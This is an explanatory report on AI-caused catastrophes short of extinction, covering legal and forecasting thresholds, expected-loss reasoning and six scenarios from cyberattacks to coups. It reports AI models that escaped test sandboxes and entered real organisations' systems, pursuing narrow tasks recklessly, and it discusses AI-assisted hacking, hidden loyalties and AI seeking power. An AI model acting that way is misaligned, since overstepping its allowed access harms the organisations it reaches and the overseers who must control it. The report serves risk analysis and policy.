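# AI catastrophes short of human extinction: how likely they are, how they spread and how to rank them

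## What counts as a catastrophe short of extinction?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to disasters that are far larger than ordinary accidents but leave humanity alive and able to rebuild. Common examples are an attack on a power grid, an epidemic started with an engineered germ, a banking failure and a war that starts from a misread warning. An intermediate catastrophe here means an event that kills at least dozens of people, or does comparable damage, without causing human extinction. Researchers, legislators and AI companies all call such events "catastrophic", but they disagree widely about how much harm an event must cause to qualify.

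Most definitions of catastrophe in use set one threshold for deaths and another for money or lost services, and count any event that crosses either. They need both thresholds to cover events that do very different kinds of harm. If card payments, bank transfers and cash machines stopped working across a large country for a week, shops could accept only the cash people already had, employers could not pay wages, and pharmacies would have to close or give credit, but few people would die. This would be an infrastructure-scale event, the loss of a service on which a region or country depends. An epidemic that killed a million people in a year while payments kept working would be a mass-casualty event, one that kills many people directly. Both events are too big to handle the way people handle everyday accidents, but a society can recover from either.

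### The thresholds now in use

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on the most capable AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, the first of these laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (text reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

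Those conditions matter as much as the numbers. A payments failure that began with faulty AI-written banking software would probably fall outside the definition however much it cost, because it didn't involve a weapon, a crime or an AI escaping control. The definition also exempts lawful federal government activity, which excludes much of what could go wrong in military use.

The figure of 50 is largely arbitrary. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier draft of SB 53 that set the threshold at 100 people. New York's RAISE Act also began at 100 deaths, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier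 AI Models* (2026). Its definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's nearly word for word. Neither law counts a fall in share values as a loss of property, so a stock market crash could wipe out trillions of dollars without reaching the $1 billion threshold. Illinois has a "virtually identical" definition that also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws may be short-lived, because a draft federal bill would override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

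AI companies set their own thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Forecasters also need thresholds, because a question without one has no definite answer. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and the public. Its 2026 wave on major risks, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), included separate questions about a "harm event" and about a global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several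 rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT FutureTech publishes the full rubric, which describes each level separately for ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy.

Most academic definitions set a higher threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophe" for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković gave an older, widely used and deliberately loose definition in the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They counted 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage as a catastrophe, but not 10,000 deaths or $10 billion, and left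 the range in between vague.

| Definition | People | Money | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, text in AGORA | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property | Single incident; weapon help, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or loss of control |
| New York RAISE Act, text from the New York State Senate | Same as California | Same | Same; from January 1, 2027 |
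| LEAP harm event, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths | $100 billion | Before the end of 2050 |
| OpenAI "severe harm", April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| Delphi "catastrophic" level, Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Or, for example, continental infrastructure collapse; within five years |
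| Catastrophic risk, Chin | Several million deaths | None | Or severe disruption of the global order |
| Global catastrophe, Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths is enough; 10,000 is not | $10 trillion is enough; $10 billion is not | Vague in between |
| Catastrophic risk, Grey and Segerie | About 10% of humanity affected | None | Recovery remains possible |
| LEAP global catastrophe, Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of humanity dead | None | Within five years |

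A tenth of humanity is now more than 800 million people, about 16 million times the threshold of 50 in the American laws. An AI-assisted poisoning that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's law, but only "substantial" in the Delphi rubric, the middle of five levels, which covers 1 to 99 casualties. The epidemic that killed a million people is 20,000 times California's threshold and right at the edge of the rubric's top level, yet well short of Bostrom and Ćirković's 10 million. Even the 1918 influenza would not meet the strictest threshold, a tenth of humanity, on deaths alone. Grey and Segerie, who list it among historical catastrophes, put its toll at 50 to 100 million, or roughly 3% to 6% of the 1.8 billion or so people then alive. It belongs on their list only because they also count people who were affected but survived.

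The week without payments is harder to place. In the rubric's infrastructure column, the collapse of a national service is "severe", one level below the top. In the financial column, it would be "catastrophic" once losses passed $100 billion, and experts had to use the highest level that applied. A loss of $50 billion has no level, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues warn that the anchors at a given level may not be equivalent, and whether any of these thresholds for deaths and for money agree is a separate problem. So if one person calls an AI catastrophe likely and another calls it remote, they may disagree only about what "catastrophe" means.

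### Extinction and existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Grey and Segerie include the permanent disempowerment of humanity by advanced AI and a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. Such a regime might come to power without killing anyone, while a plague that killed half of humanity might not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. The distinction therefore depends on permanence rather than the death toll. Nobody can observe permanence at the time, so people living in the first year of an AI-backed dictatorship would not know whether it was an existential catastrophe.

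Authors also differ on whether the categories overlap. Chin treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks, while Grey and Segerie treat the two as distinct because they define a catastrophe as allowing recovery. This difference changes what a published probability means. The LEAP question about the death of more than 10% of humanity has no upper limit, so forecasts must include the chance that everyone dies. To get the probability of a disaster on that scale that some people survive, readers have to subtract the probability of extinction.

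### Probability, severity and expected loss

Probability is how likely an event is within a stated period, and severity is how much harm it does. Expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. Exceedance probability, written P(X ≥ x), is the chance that an event's size X reaches or passes a chosen threshold x within a given period.

In a hypothetical example, a country will suffer at most one disaster in the next ten years, which could be any of three sizes.

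| Deaths | Chance in ten years | Expected deaths | Chance of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 11.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The expected loss is 1,110 deaths, and about 90% of it comes from the rarest outcome. Two officials who accept every number in this table can still correctly give chances of catastrophe that differ by a factor of 111, because the chance is 11.1% with a threshold of 50 deaths and 0.1% with a threshold of a million.

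The choice of measure can also reverse a decision. Halving the chance of the smallest disaster would cut the first official's figure from 11.1% to 6.1% and prevent five expected deaths. Halving the chance of the largest would cut that figure only to 11.05% but prevent 500 expected deaths. An exceedance probability at one threshold gives no information about how far beyond it an event may go, so probabilities at a series of thresholds are needed. Plotted against size, they form a curve, and the area under the curve is the expected loss. Here the area is 11.1% of the first 100 deaths, plus 1.1% of the next 9,900, plus 0.1% of the remaining 990,000, which is 11.1 + 108.9 + 990, or 1,110 again.

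Some forecasting work already has roughly this form. The Delphi experts divided 100 points among the five levels of harm for each risk, so adding the points for "severe" and "catastrophic" gives their probability of at least severe harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, covers several severity thresholds and time horizons.

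The time horizon should be chosen as carefully as the death threshold. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counted four pandemics at the scale of a million deaths in the last hundred years: COVID, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the influenza of 1957–58. That is a rate of 4% a year. If each year is independent, the chance of at least one such pandemic is 1 − (1 − 0.04)^10, or 33.5%, over ten years and 64% over 25 years. The group's forecasters gave a lower estimate of 22% for a natural pandemic of that size in ten years. Even a historical count involves judgement, and this one depends on its starting date, because the influenza of 1918–20 fell just outside the window.

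### Three meanings of "caused by AI"

A threshold specifies how large an event must be, but not whether to attribute it to AI. The claim that AI caused a disaster can mean that the disaster would not have happened without AI, that AI made it more likely, or that AI made it larger.

Take another invented case, a decade with twelve disasters that each kill 60 people.

- In two of them, an AI system running a chemical plant without supervision opened the wrong valve, and nothing else would have done so.
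- Six were cyberattacks on hospitals by criminals who used AI to write their code. Judging by earlier decades, about two such attacks would have happened anyway.
- Four were fires that started without any AI, but AI dispatch software sent the crews to the wrong streets. Each fire would otherwise have killed 40.

Two events count if AI must be demonstrably necessary, and eight count if it is enough that AI made an event more likely. An analyst who wants only the excess would count six, because AI added about four cyberattacks to the two that would have happened anyway, though no investigator could tell which four. All twelve count if making an event larger also qualifies. The fires would all have happened without AI but would not have passed a 50-death threshold, so whether AI was necessary depends on whether we are explaining the fires themselves or their passing the threshold.

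Definitions in use vary across this range. California's "materially contribute" is broad enough to cover all three meanings, though the law includes a partial test of necessity because it excludes information that someone could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The original RAISE bill was narrower: harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. A forecasting question in Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* requires AI to be the primary cause, in the sense of legal or moral fault. The collapse of a bridge that an AI designed would count if no human had reviewed the design. In Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI,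 but not if the AI served only as a research assistant. Another question, listed in Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), concerns events "precipitated by AI malfunction".

These definitions disagree about the epidemic, in which a trained biologist plans an attack, gets expert-level laboratory advice from a chatbot and releases a germ that kills a million people. The attack clearly meets California's definition, provided that the advice was not available elsewhere. It fails the research-assistant test. It also fails the malfunction test, because the chatbot worked as its user wished.

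The loosest meaning of "AI catastrophe", any disaster involving AI, will become less informative as AI is used more widely. Some forecasters in the LEAP survey argued that AI is becoming so involved in every way a disaster could happen that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial separate risks. Once AI software helps to run most hospitals, power grids and armies, it will have played some part in almost every large disaster, including earthquakes. We would then learn little about AI's effects by counting the disasters that involved it. It would be more useful to compare the number and size of disasters with what they would have been without AI.

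## How could AI cause one?

Six scenarios cover most of the ways people expect AI to cause an intermediate catastrophe. Each definition describes an event without specifying its size, because any of the six could be small or very large.

- Cyberattack: attackers use AI to disable the computers behind a country's banking, power or water.
- Infrastructure error: an AI system that runs such a service makes a mistake and the service fails, with no attacker involved.
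- Engineered epidemic: someone uses AI to help make a germ that spreads between people, and releases it.
- Military escalation: a misjudgement that AI helped to produce starts a war or greatly enlarges one.
- Financial crash: automated trading or credit decisions cause a collapse in prices or lending that reaches the wider economy.
- Seizure of power: a small group uses AI to take control of a state, or to keep it, outside the law.

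A cyberattack and an infrastructure error might each black out a city, but they are separate scenarios because an attacker can study the repairs and strike again.

### Misuse, error and unintended goals

A blackout could begin with misuse, if criminals used AI to break into a grid operator's computers and demanded money. It could begin with an error, if a forecasting model underestimated demand on a cold evening and left too few power stations running. It could also begin with an AI pursuing a goal its owners never intended. For example, if the operator told an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to cut costs, the agent might shut down backup equipment that nobody had told it to keep. Chin makes a related distinction between models that succeed at something people do not want and models that fail at something people do want.

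Most of the other scenarios have several possible causes too. A crash could follow from deliberate market manipulation, a bad credit model, or trading agents that learned to profit from large price swings. A war could start with a forged video, a misread radar image, or a drone that crossed a border to reach its target. An epidemic would most likely be started deliberately, although an AI-designed experiment could also go wrong in a legitimate laboratory. A seizure of power normally requires an ambitious person, but some researchers worry that an AI system could pursue power for itself.

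Events in 2026 showed how easily these origins mix. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported.

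Anthropic later found a fourth case and describes all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In the tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Human error therefore made the incidents possible, but Anthropic judged that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

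The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Misconfiguration does not explain the incident, because AISI gave the model internet access deliberately.

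These cases show that a model can break into a real organisation when nobody wants it to. They are weaker evidence about everyday use, because the testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its released models. They were also rare, as Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of tests and training and found no other case as severe as its four. Unauthorised access to a handful of organisations is far less serious than the loss of a service that a country depends on.

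### Cyberattack on banking, power or water

To disable a public service, attackers have to find a weakness, get into an organisation's network, reach the machines that run the service, and stop or damage those machines faster than staff can restore them. An attack can fail at any step, and stealing files from an office computer is much easier than stopping a payment system. AI can give unskilled people new abilities, and it can let skilled people work faster and try many targets at once.

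The best evidence on whether AI can make up for an attacker's lack of skill comes from the breaches at South Korean financial firms in October 2026. The attacker used an AI security-testing tool and several language models and took data from the firms, according to *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, which recovered records of the attacker's AI sessions. When Moon (2026) asked Adam Meyers, the head of CrowdStrike's investigating team, what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled person to do, Meyers answered "All of it" (*AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*).

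By October 14, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records, but had found no evidence that the attacker took account or card numbers (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Nobody had firmly identified the attacker. CrowdStrike thought it was probably a Chinese-speaking individual who wanted money, while the police were still considering an organised group (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

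Meyers also blamed the victims' security. Several firms had left openings in systems for employees or loan brokers, outside their core banking platforms, and regulators found deficiencies such as missing updates at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed. AI made up for the attacker's lack of skill, but this case doesn't show how the same person would have fared against well-kept systems. Customers also lost privacy, whereas in the scenario they would lose access to their money. An earlier attack did damage closer to the scenario's. It used ransomware, which locks up a victim's systems so that criminals can demand payment, but it disrupted only one company, Seoul Guarantee Insurance, for 64 hours, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026).

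An attack could spread much further through a component that many organisations share. PHP, a programming language, runs about 70% of websites, and in October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known together as PHP2Shell. A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024, but work stalled because the security team could not agree on a fix and nobody knew a practical way to exploit the flaw. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was using AI, reported a way to take over servers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

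That coincidence is worrying because it suggests that attackers with similar tools could have found the flaw too. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the patches came out. Yet the wave of hacks that many expected did not come. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) attributes this to the maintainers giving the largest web hosts the patches in advance, and to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

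The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others had limited access to their sites as a precaution. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The quiet outcome can't settle that, because nothing happens when a precaution works or when it wasn't needed. Many servers still lacked the repairs at the end of October, so the danger had not passed. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported that the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which was an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. Even a mass attack would mostly have hit websites, though, because the machinery of power stations and waterworks generally runs on other software.

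Encryption is an even more widely shared component, since it protects card payments, software updates and remote commands to equipment. Around the start of December 2026, US officials urged organisations to replace their cryptography faster because of unpublished discoveries about systems now in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discoveries were separate from results on newer forms of encryption that an Anthropic model had just produced. The warnings are good evidence that one discovery could expose banking, power and water together, but they only weakly support the idea that AI would be the cause. They also concerned a weakness, and turning a weakness into an attack takes several more steps.

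A country's utilities use many kinds of equipment, and staff can sometimes run them by hand, so a single method of attack rarely works everywhere. Criminals who want a ransom also need their victims to be able to pay. Attackers could prepare quietly for weeks or months, then cut off a service within minutes. Engineers can usually restore damaged software from backups in days or weeks, but if the attack destroyed large transformers, replacing them could take more than a year. Deaths from the loss of heating, clean water or hospital equipment would depend mainly on how long the outage lasted.

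### Error in AI-run infrastructure

Suppose a water company lets an AI system set pumps and chemical doses across a region. For two years it does this better than the staff did, and the company cuts the night shift. Then a supplier's update makes the system misread one type of sensor, and it doses the water wrongly at every plant with that sensor. The few remaining operators take hours to work out why, because each plant's screen shows normal readings.

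Faulty updates and inattentive operators existed long before AI. But AI gives operators a reason to hand over decisions that people used to make, and it makes those decisions harder to inspect. It also encourages many companies to rely on the same few models. This shared reliance raises the risk of a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or model.

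Sharing one AI model can make simultaneous failures much more likely without changing the average number of failures. If 20 water companies each have a 5% chance that their control system fails badly in a given year, an average of one company fails per year. If their systems are unrelated and fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in 90 million. If they all use one model that either works everywhere or fails everywhere, the average is still one failure per year, but the chance that ten or more fail together is 5%. Real companies would fall somewhere between these extremes.

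Failures can also interact. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small faults in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into a disaster even when each part appears to work as intended. A failed water supply might force a power station to shut down for lack of cooling, and the loss of power might then stop pumps elsewhere. This would be a cascade, in which a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it.

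Direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin. The closest comes from Anthropic's test incidents, which exposed a supervision problem. One break-in happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after a first search of roughly 141,000 records had missed it. A utility would notice a blackout at once, but it might not notice an agent that had been overstepping its instructions for months before anything failed. However, Anthropic's agents were working on hacking exercises, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often a system built to run pumps or power lines would go wrong.

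Operators can limit the damage from an AI's error by switching the AI off, but they usually can't stop an attacker this way. Switching it off works only if enough trained people remain to run the service by hand. Automatic cut-outs that shut down a pump or power line when it goes outside safe limits also help, if they don't depend on the same model. The failure could take seconds. Recovery would probably take hours or days if the equipment survived, and much longer if people no longer knew how to operate it.

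### Engineered epidemic

For AI to contribute to a deliberate epidemic, someone must want to cause one, obtain expert knowledge and materials, do the laboratory work successfully and release a germ that spreads. Health authorities must then fail to contain it. AI could supply advice that once required years of training, and specialised biological models might help design a germ. AI can't supply the intent, and most of the physical work still requires people and equipment.

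Tests of biological knowledge give more alarming results. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. But an exam is easier than an experiment, because answering a question correctly doesn't require carrying out the procedure.

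*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested that gap directly. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of the other group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain those differences too. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. That result may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026, and the trial did not test what AI adds for someone with laboratory training.

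In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research to make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, progressively more harmful, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Anthropic noted that such research could be used to develop vaccines as well as weapons. The case shows that people bring sensitive biological work to general-purpose models and that a company can sometimes refuse it. No germ was made, and the request doesn't prove that anyone planned an attack. The same article describes a bioweapon scenario from a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, in which people rather than autonomous AI oversee and carry out the attack.

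Unlike an outage or an explosion, an epidemic can keep growing until it has infected everyone it can reach. If cases doubled every week, 100 infections would become about 100,000 in ten weeks. Growth slows when people gain immunity, avoid one another or get vaccines and treatment. A germ that quickly makes people very ill may also spread less, because they stay at home or go to hospital, but there are exceptions. People could stop an outbreak if they found it early enough, but a release could go unnoticed for weeks while the epidemic grew, and nobody can recall a germ that has spread around the world.

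### Military misjudgement and escalation

During a crisis, an AI system that analyses satellite images might label a routine movement of missiles as preparation for an attack. Officers have ten minutes to advise their government, and the system has been right before. The government strikes first, the other side retaliates, and each then reads the other's defensive moves as proof of hostile intent. People make every decision in this example, but AI gives them a confident, wrong assessment and quickens the pace, leaving them little time to question it. AI systems on both sides could make matters worse by reacting to each other.

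The most serious recent case involved military targeting. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cited press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and over-reliance on AI.

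AI's role remains disputed. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

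If old intelligence still listed the school as a military building, analysts without AI might have chosen it too. But AI could have made the error more likely by adding targets faster than people could check them. Minab had by far the highest death toll of the incidents here, high enough to count as an intermediate catastrophe if investigators confirmed that AI contributed. The strike still would not fit this scenario, because it took place in a war that had already begun and the scenario requires AI to start or greatly enlarge one.

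The largest escalation would be to nuclear weapons. According to ABC News, RAND concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause their use, because command and control has strict safeguards. RAND added that this could change if governments built AI into the chain of nuclear decisions, or if an AI system gained unauthorised access to it.

The size of a non-nuclear war depends on the forces and alliances involved and on whether leaders can talk to each other. A mistaken strike can happen in minutes, while a conventional war can last years. If there is time to check a warning, leaders can call off a response. A ceasefire can stop further killing, but each side's losses make it harder to back down.

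### Financial crash

A crash caused by automated trading would start with a shock, such as a false report that a large bank had failed. Automated systems with similar instructions sell at the same moment, and prices fall. The fall pushes other investors past their loss limits, forcing them to sell too. Prices can recover within minutes, as American shares largely did in the "flash crash" of May 2010. The damage is much greater if borrowers who pledged those assets as collateral can't meet demands for more, and lenders stop trusting one another.

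Credit decisions could cause a slower crash. If most lenders bought credit models from a few suppliers, those models might all underestimate the same risk, such as the chance that office buildings lose their tenants. Lenders would then lend too much for several years. Once losses appeared, suppliers would update the models, lenders would all cut back at the same time, and sound businesses would struggle to renew their loans. In both kinds of crash, AI contributes mainly by making traders and lenders behave more alike. They have always copied one another, but sharing a model can make them act alike without knowing it.

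The South Korean breaches show, on a small scale, how quickly money can move. Demand deposits at the country's five largest banks fell from 675.5 trillion won on September 30 to 655.4 trillion on October 11, a drop of 3%, or about $15 billion (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). Fixed-term deposits, which had risen for five straight months, fell by another 2.7 trillion won.

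The timing fits a loss of confidence but doesn't prove one, because demand deposits also move with paydays, tax bills and share prices. Two of the five banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, were not among the four that regulators listed three days later as breached. If customers were reacting to the news, we would expect them to withdraw more from the breached banks than from those two, but the combined total doesn't separate the banks. The episode also didn't involve automated trading or lending. At most, it supports one step in the chain, that bad news about a bank's computers leads people to move their money.

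Exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, and they sometimes cancel obviously mistaken trades. Deposit insurance gives small savers less reason to rush to withdraw their money, and central banks can lend to banks that are solvent but short of cash. These measures work best against panic, but they can't make borrowers repay bad loans. A financial crisis would kill few people directly. Prices may collapse in minutes, but unemployment and bankruptcies build up over months and can persist for years.

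### Seizure of political power

A coup normally needs many people. Soldiers must obey, officials must keep the government running, and enough of the public must submit. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could weaken this protection by doing work that a would-be ruler now needs willing people to do. They worry in particular about AI systems that openly serve one leader, systems with hidden loyalties that inspections fail to detect, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable models.

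In one scenario, a head of government first puts AI systems into surveillance, policing and the armed forces, each time with a plausible reason. Control of the systems shifts to the leader's office, beyond the oversight of the courts and the legislature. After losing an election, the leader declares a false emergency. AI systems identify likely protest organisers, produce propaganda for different audiences and direct drones in place of soldiers who might refuse orders. The state can keep running even if officials resign, because software can do much of their work. A company executive or a general with control of the same systems could attempt something similar.

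None of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 described above was an attempt to take over a state. ABC News reported that Anthropic had blocked attempts to use its models for surveillance, which would be part of such a takeover but is also common in ordinary repression. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and such refusals have stopped coups. A model that takes harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, as in the test incidents, might not refuse. But the models that refused dangerous requests did so because their developer had built in restrictions. Whether AI makes seizures of power easier will therefore depend partly on who can remove those restrictions.

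For now, the main limit on such a takeover is that a ruler still needs people to guard buildings, run power stations and fight, and current AI replaces only part of that work. Rival institutions, foreign governments and competing AI companies could also resist. The final takeover might take only a day after years of preparation. Opponents have their best chance before the group controls both the armed forces and the means of organising against it. A regime counts as an intermediate catastrophe only if people could eventually remove it.

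### The six scenarios compared

| Scenario | Typical trigger | Speed | Main harm | What limits its size | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | AI-assisted intrusion into a vital service | Minutes to cut off service, after weeks or months of preparation | Lost services, then deaths if the outage lasts | Varied equipment, manual control, backups | High for software; low for destroyed equipment |
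| Infrastructure error | Faulty update, unfamiliar conditions or an agent that oversteps | Seconds to hours | Lost services, unsafe water or power | Independent cut-outs, varied suppliers, trained staff | High if staff can still take over |
| Engineered epidemic | Deliberate release of a germ made with AI's help | Weeks to spread unnoticed, then months or years | Deaths and illness | Laboratory skill, immunity, early detection, vaccines | Possible early; very low after global spread |
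| Military escalation | False warning, bad targeting or interacting automated systems | Minutes for a strike, years for a war | Deaths and destruction | Human checks, contact between leaders, nuclear safeguards | Leaders can halt it, but not undo it |
| Financial crash | Similar trading or credit models acting together | Minutes for prices, months or years for the economy | Lost savings, jobs and businesses | Trading halts, deposit insurance, central bank lending | High for mistaken trades; slow for the economy |
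| Seizure of power | A leader or small group gains control of key AI systems | Years of preparation, then days | Lost freedom, with possible repression and killing | Need for human cooperation, rival institutions | Best before control is complete; possibly none afterwards |

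## Why might limited catastrophes be more probable than extinction?

Human extinction would also be an event with at least 50 deaths, so an event with at least 50 deaths must be at least as probable as extinction. In the notation for exceedance probabilities, P(X ≥ 50) ≥ P(X ≥ 8 billion), where X is the number of deaths and 8 billion is roughly the number of people alive. This follows from the definitions alone, so it is not evidence about what AI will do.

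People disagree about a stronger claim, that AI is more likely to cause a limited catastrophe, which kills at least 50 people but not everyone, than extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will kill at least 50 people by some date and a 5% chance that it will kill everyone. That leaves 15% for a limited catastrophe, three times the probability of extinction. A second forecaster also gives 20% for at least 50 deaths but 12% for extinction, which leaves 8% for a limited catastrophe. Both forecasts are consistent, but only the first supports the stronger claim.

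### The sizes of past disasters

Human heights follow a bell curve, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. Disasters vary far more. In the 1940s the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found that wars become rarer at a fairly steady rate as their death tolls rise, with no size at which they suddenly stop. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy tail: very large events are rare, but far more common than a bell curve implies. The simplest formula for it is a power law:

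P(X ≥ x) = (x/m)^(−a)

Here m is the size of the smallest event counted, and the exponent a sets how quickly events become rarer as size increases. Compared with events above a given size, events at least ten times that size are ten times rarer if a = 1, but only about three times rarer if a = 0.5.

If m is 50 deaths, a toll of 8 billion is 160 million times larger. With a = 1, the probability falls by a factor of 160 million between those two tolls. With a = 0.5, the tail is much heavier, but the probability still falls by the square root of 160 million, or a factor of about 12,600. That means only about one in 12,600 events that killed at least 50 people would kill everyone.

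In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) estimated how likely an attack as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, 2001 had been. They took a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, removed the September 11 attack, and fitted curves to the rest. Under a power law, each attack had about a one in 37,000 chance of causing at least 2,749 deaths, which amounts to a 30% chance of at least one such attack among the 13,274. Two other curves that fitted the data about as well gave 11% and 19%.

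The chance of another attack on that scale depends as much on the number of attacks as on the curve. For 2012 to 2021, the three curves put it at 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000. So if AI enabled more people to attempt attacks, it would make a very large one more probable even if it made no single attack deadlier.

Wars have a heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 conflicts from the last 2,000 years and found an exponent of about 0.67 for those with more than 25,000 deaths. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite average death toll, but a war can't kill more people than exist, so they capped the curve at the world's population. For the largest wars, scaled to today's population, the capped curve gives an average of about 37 million deaths. That is roughly twice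 the 18 million in the historical record, because the worst wars that the curve allows haven't happened yet.

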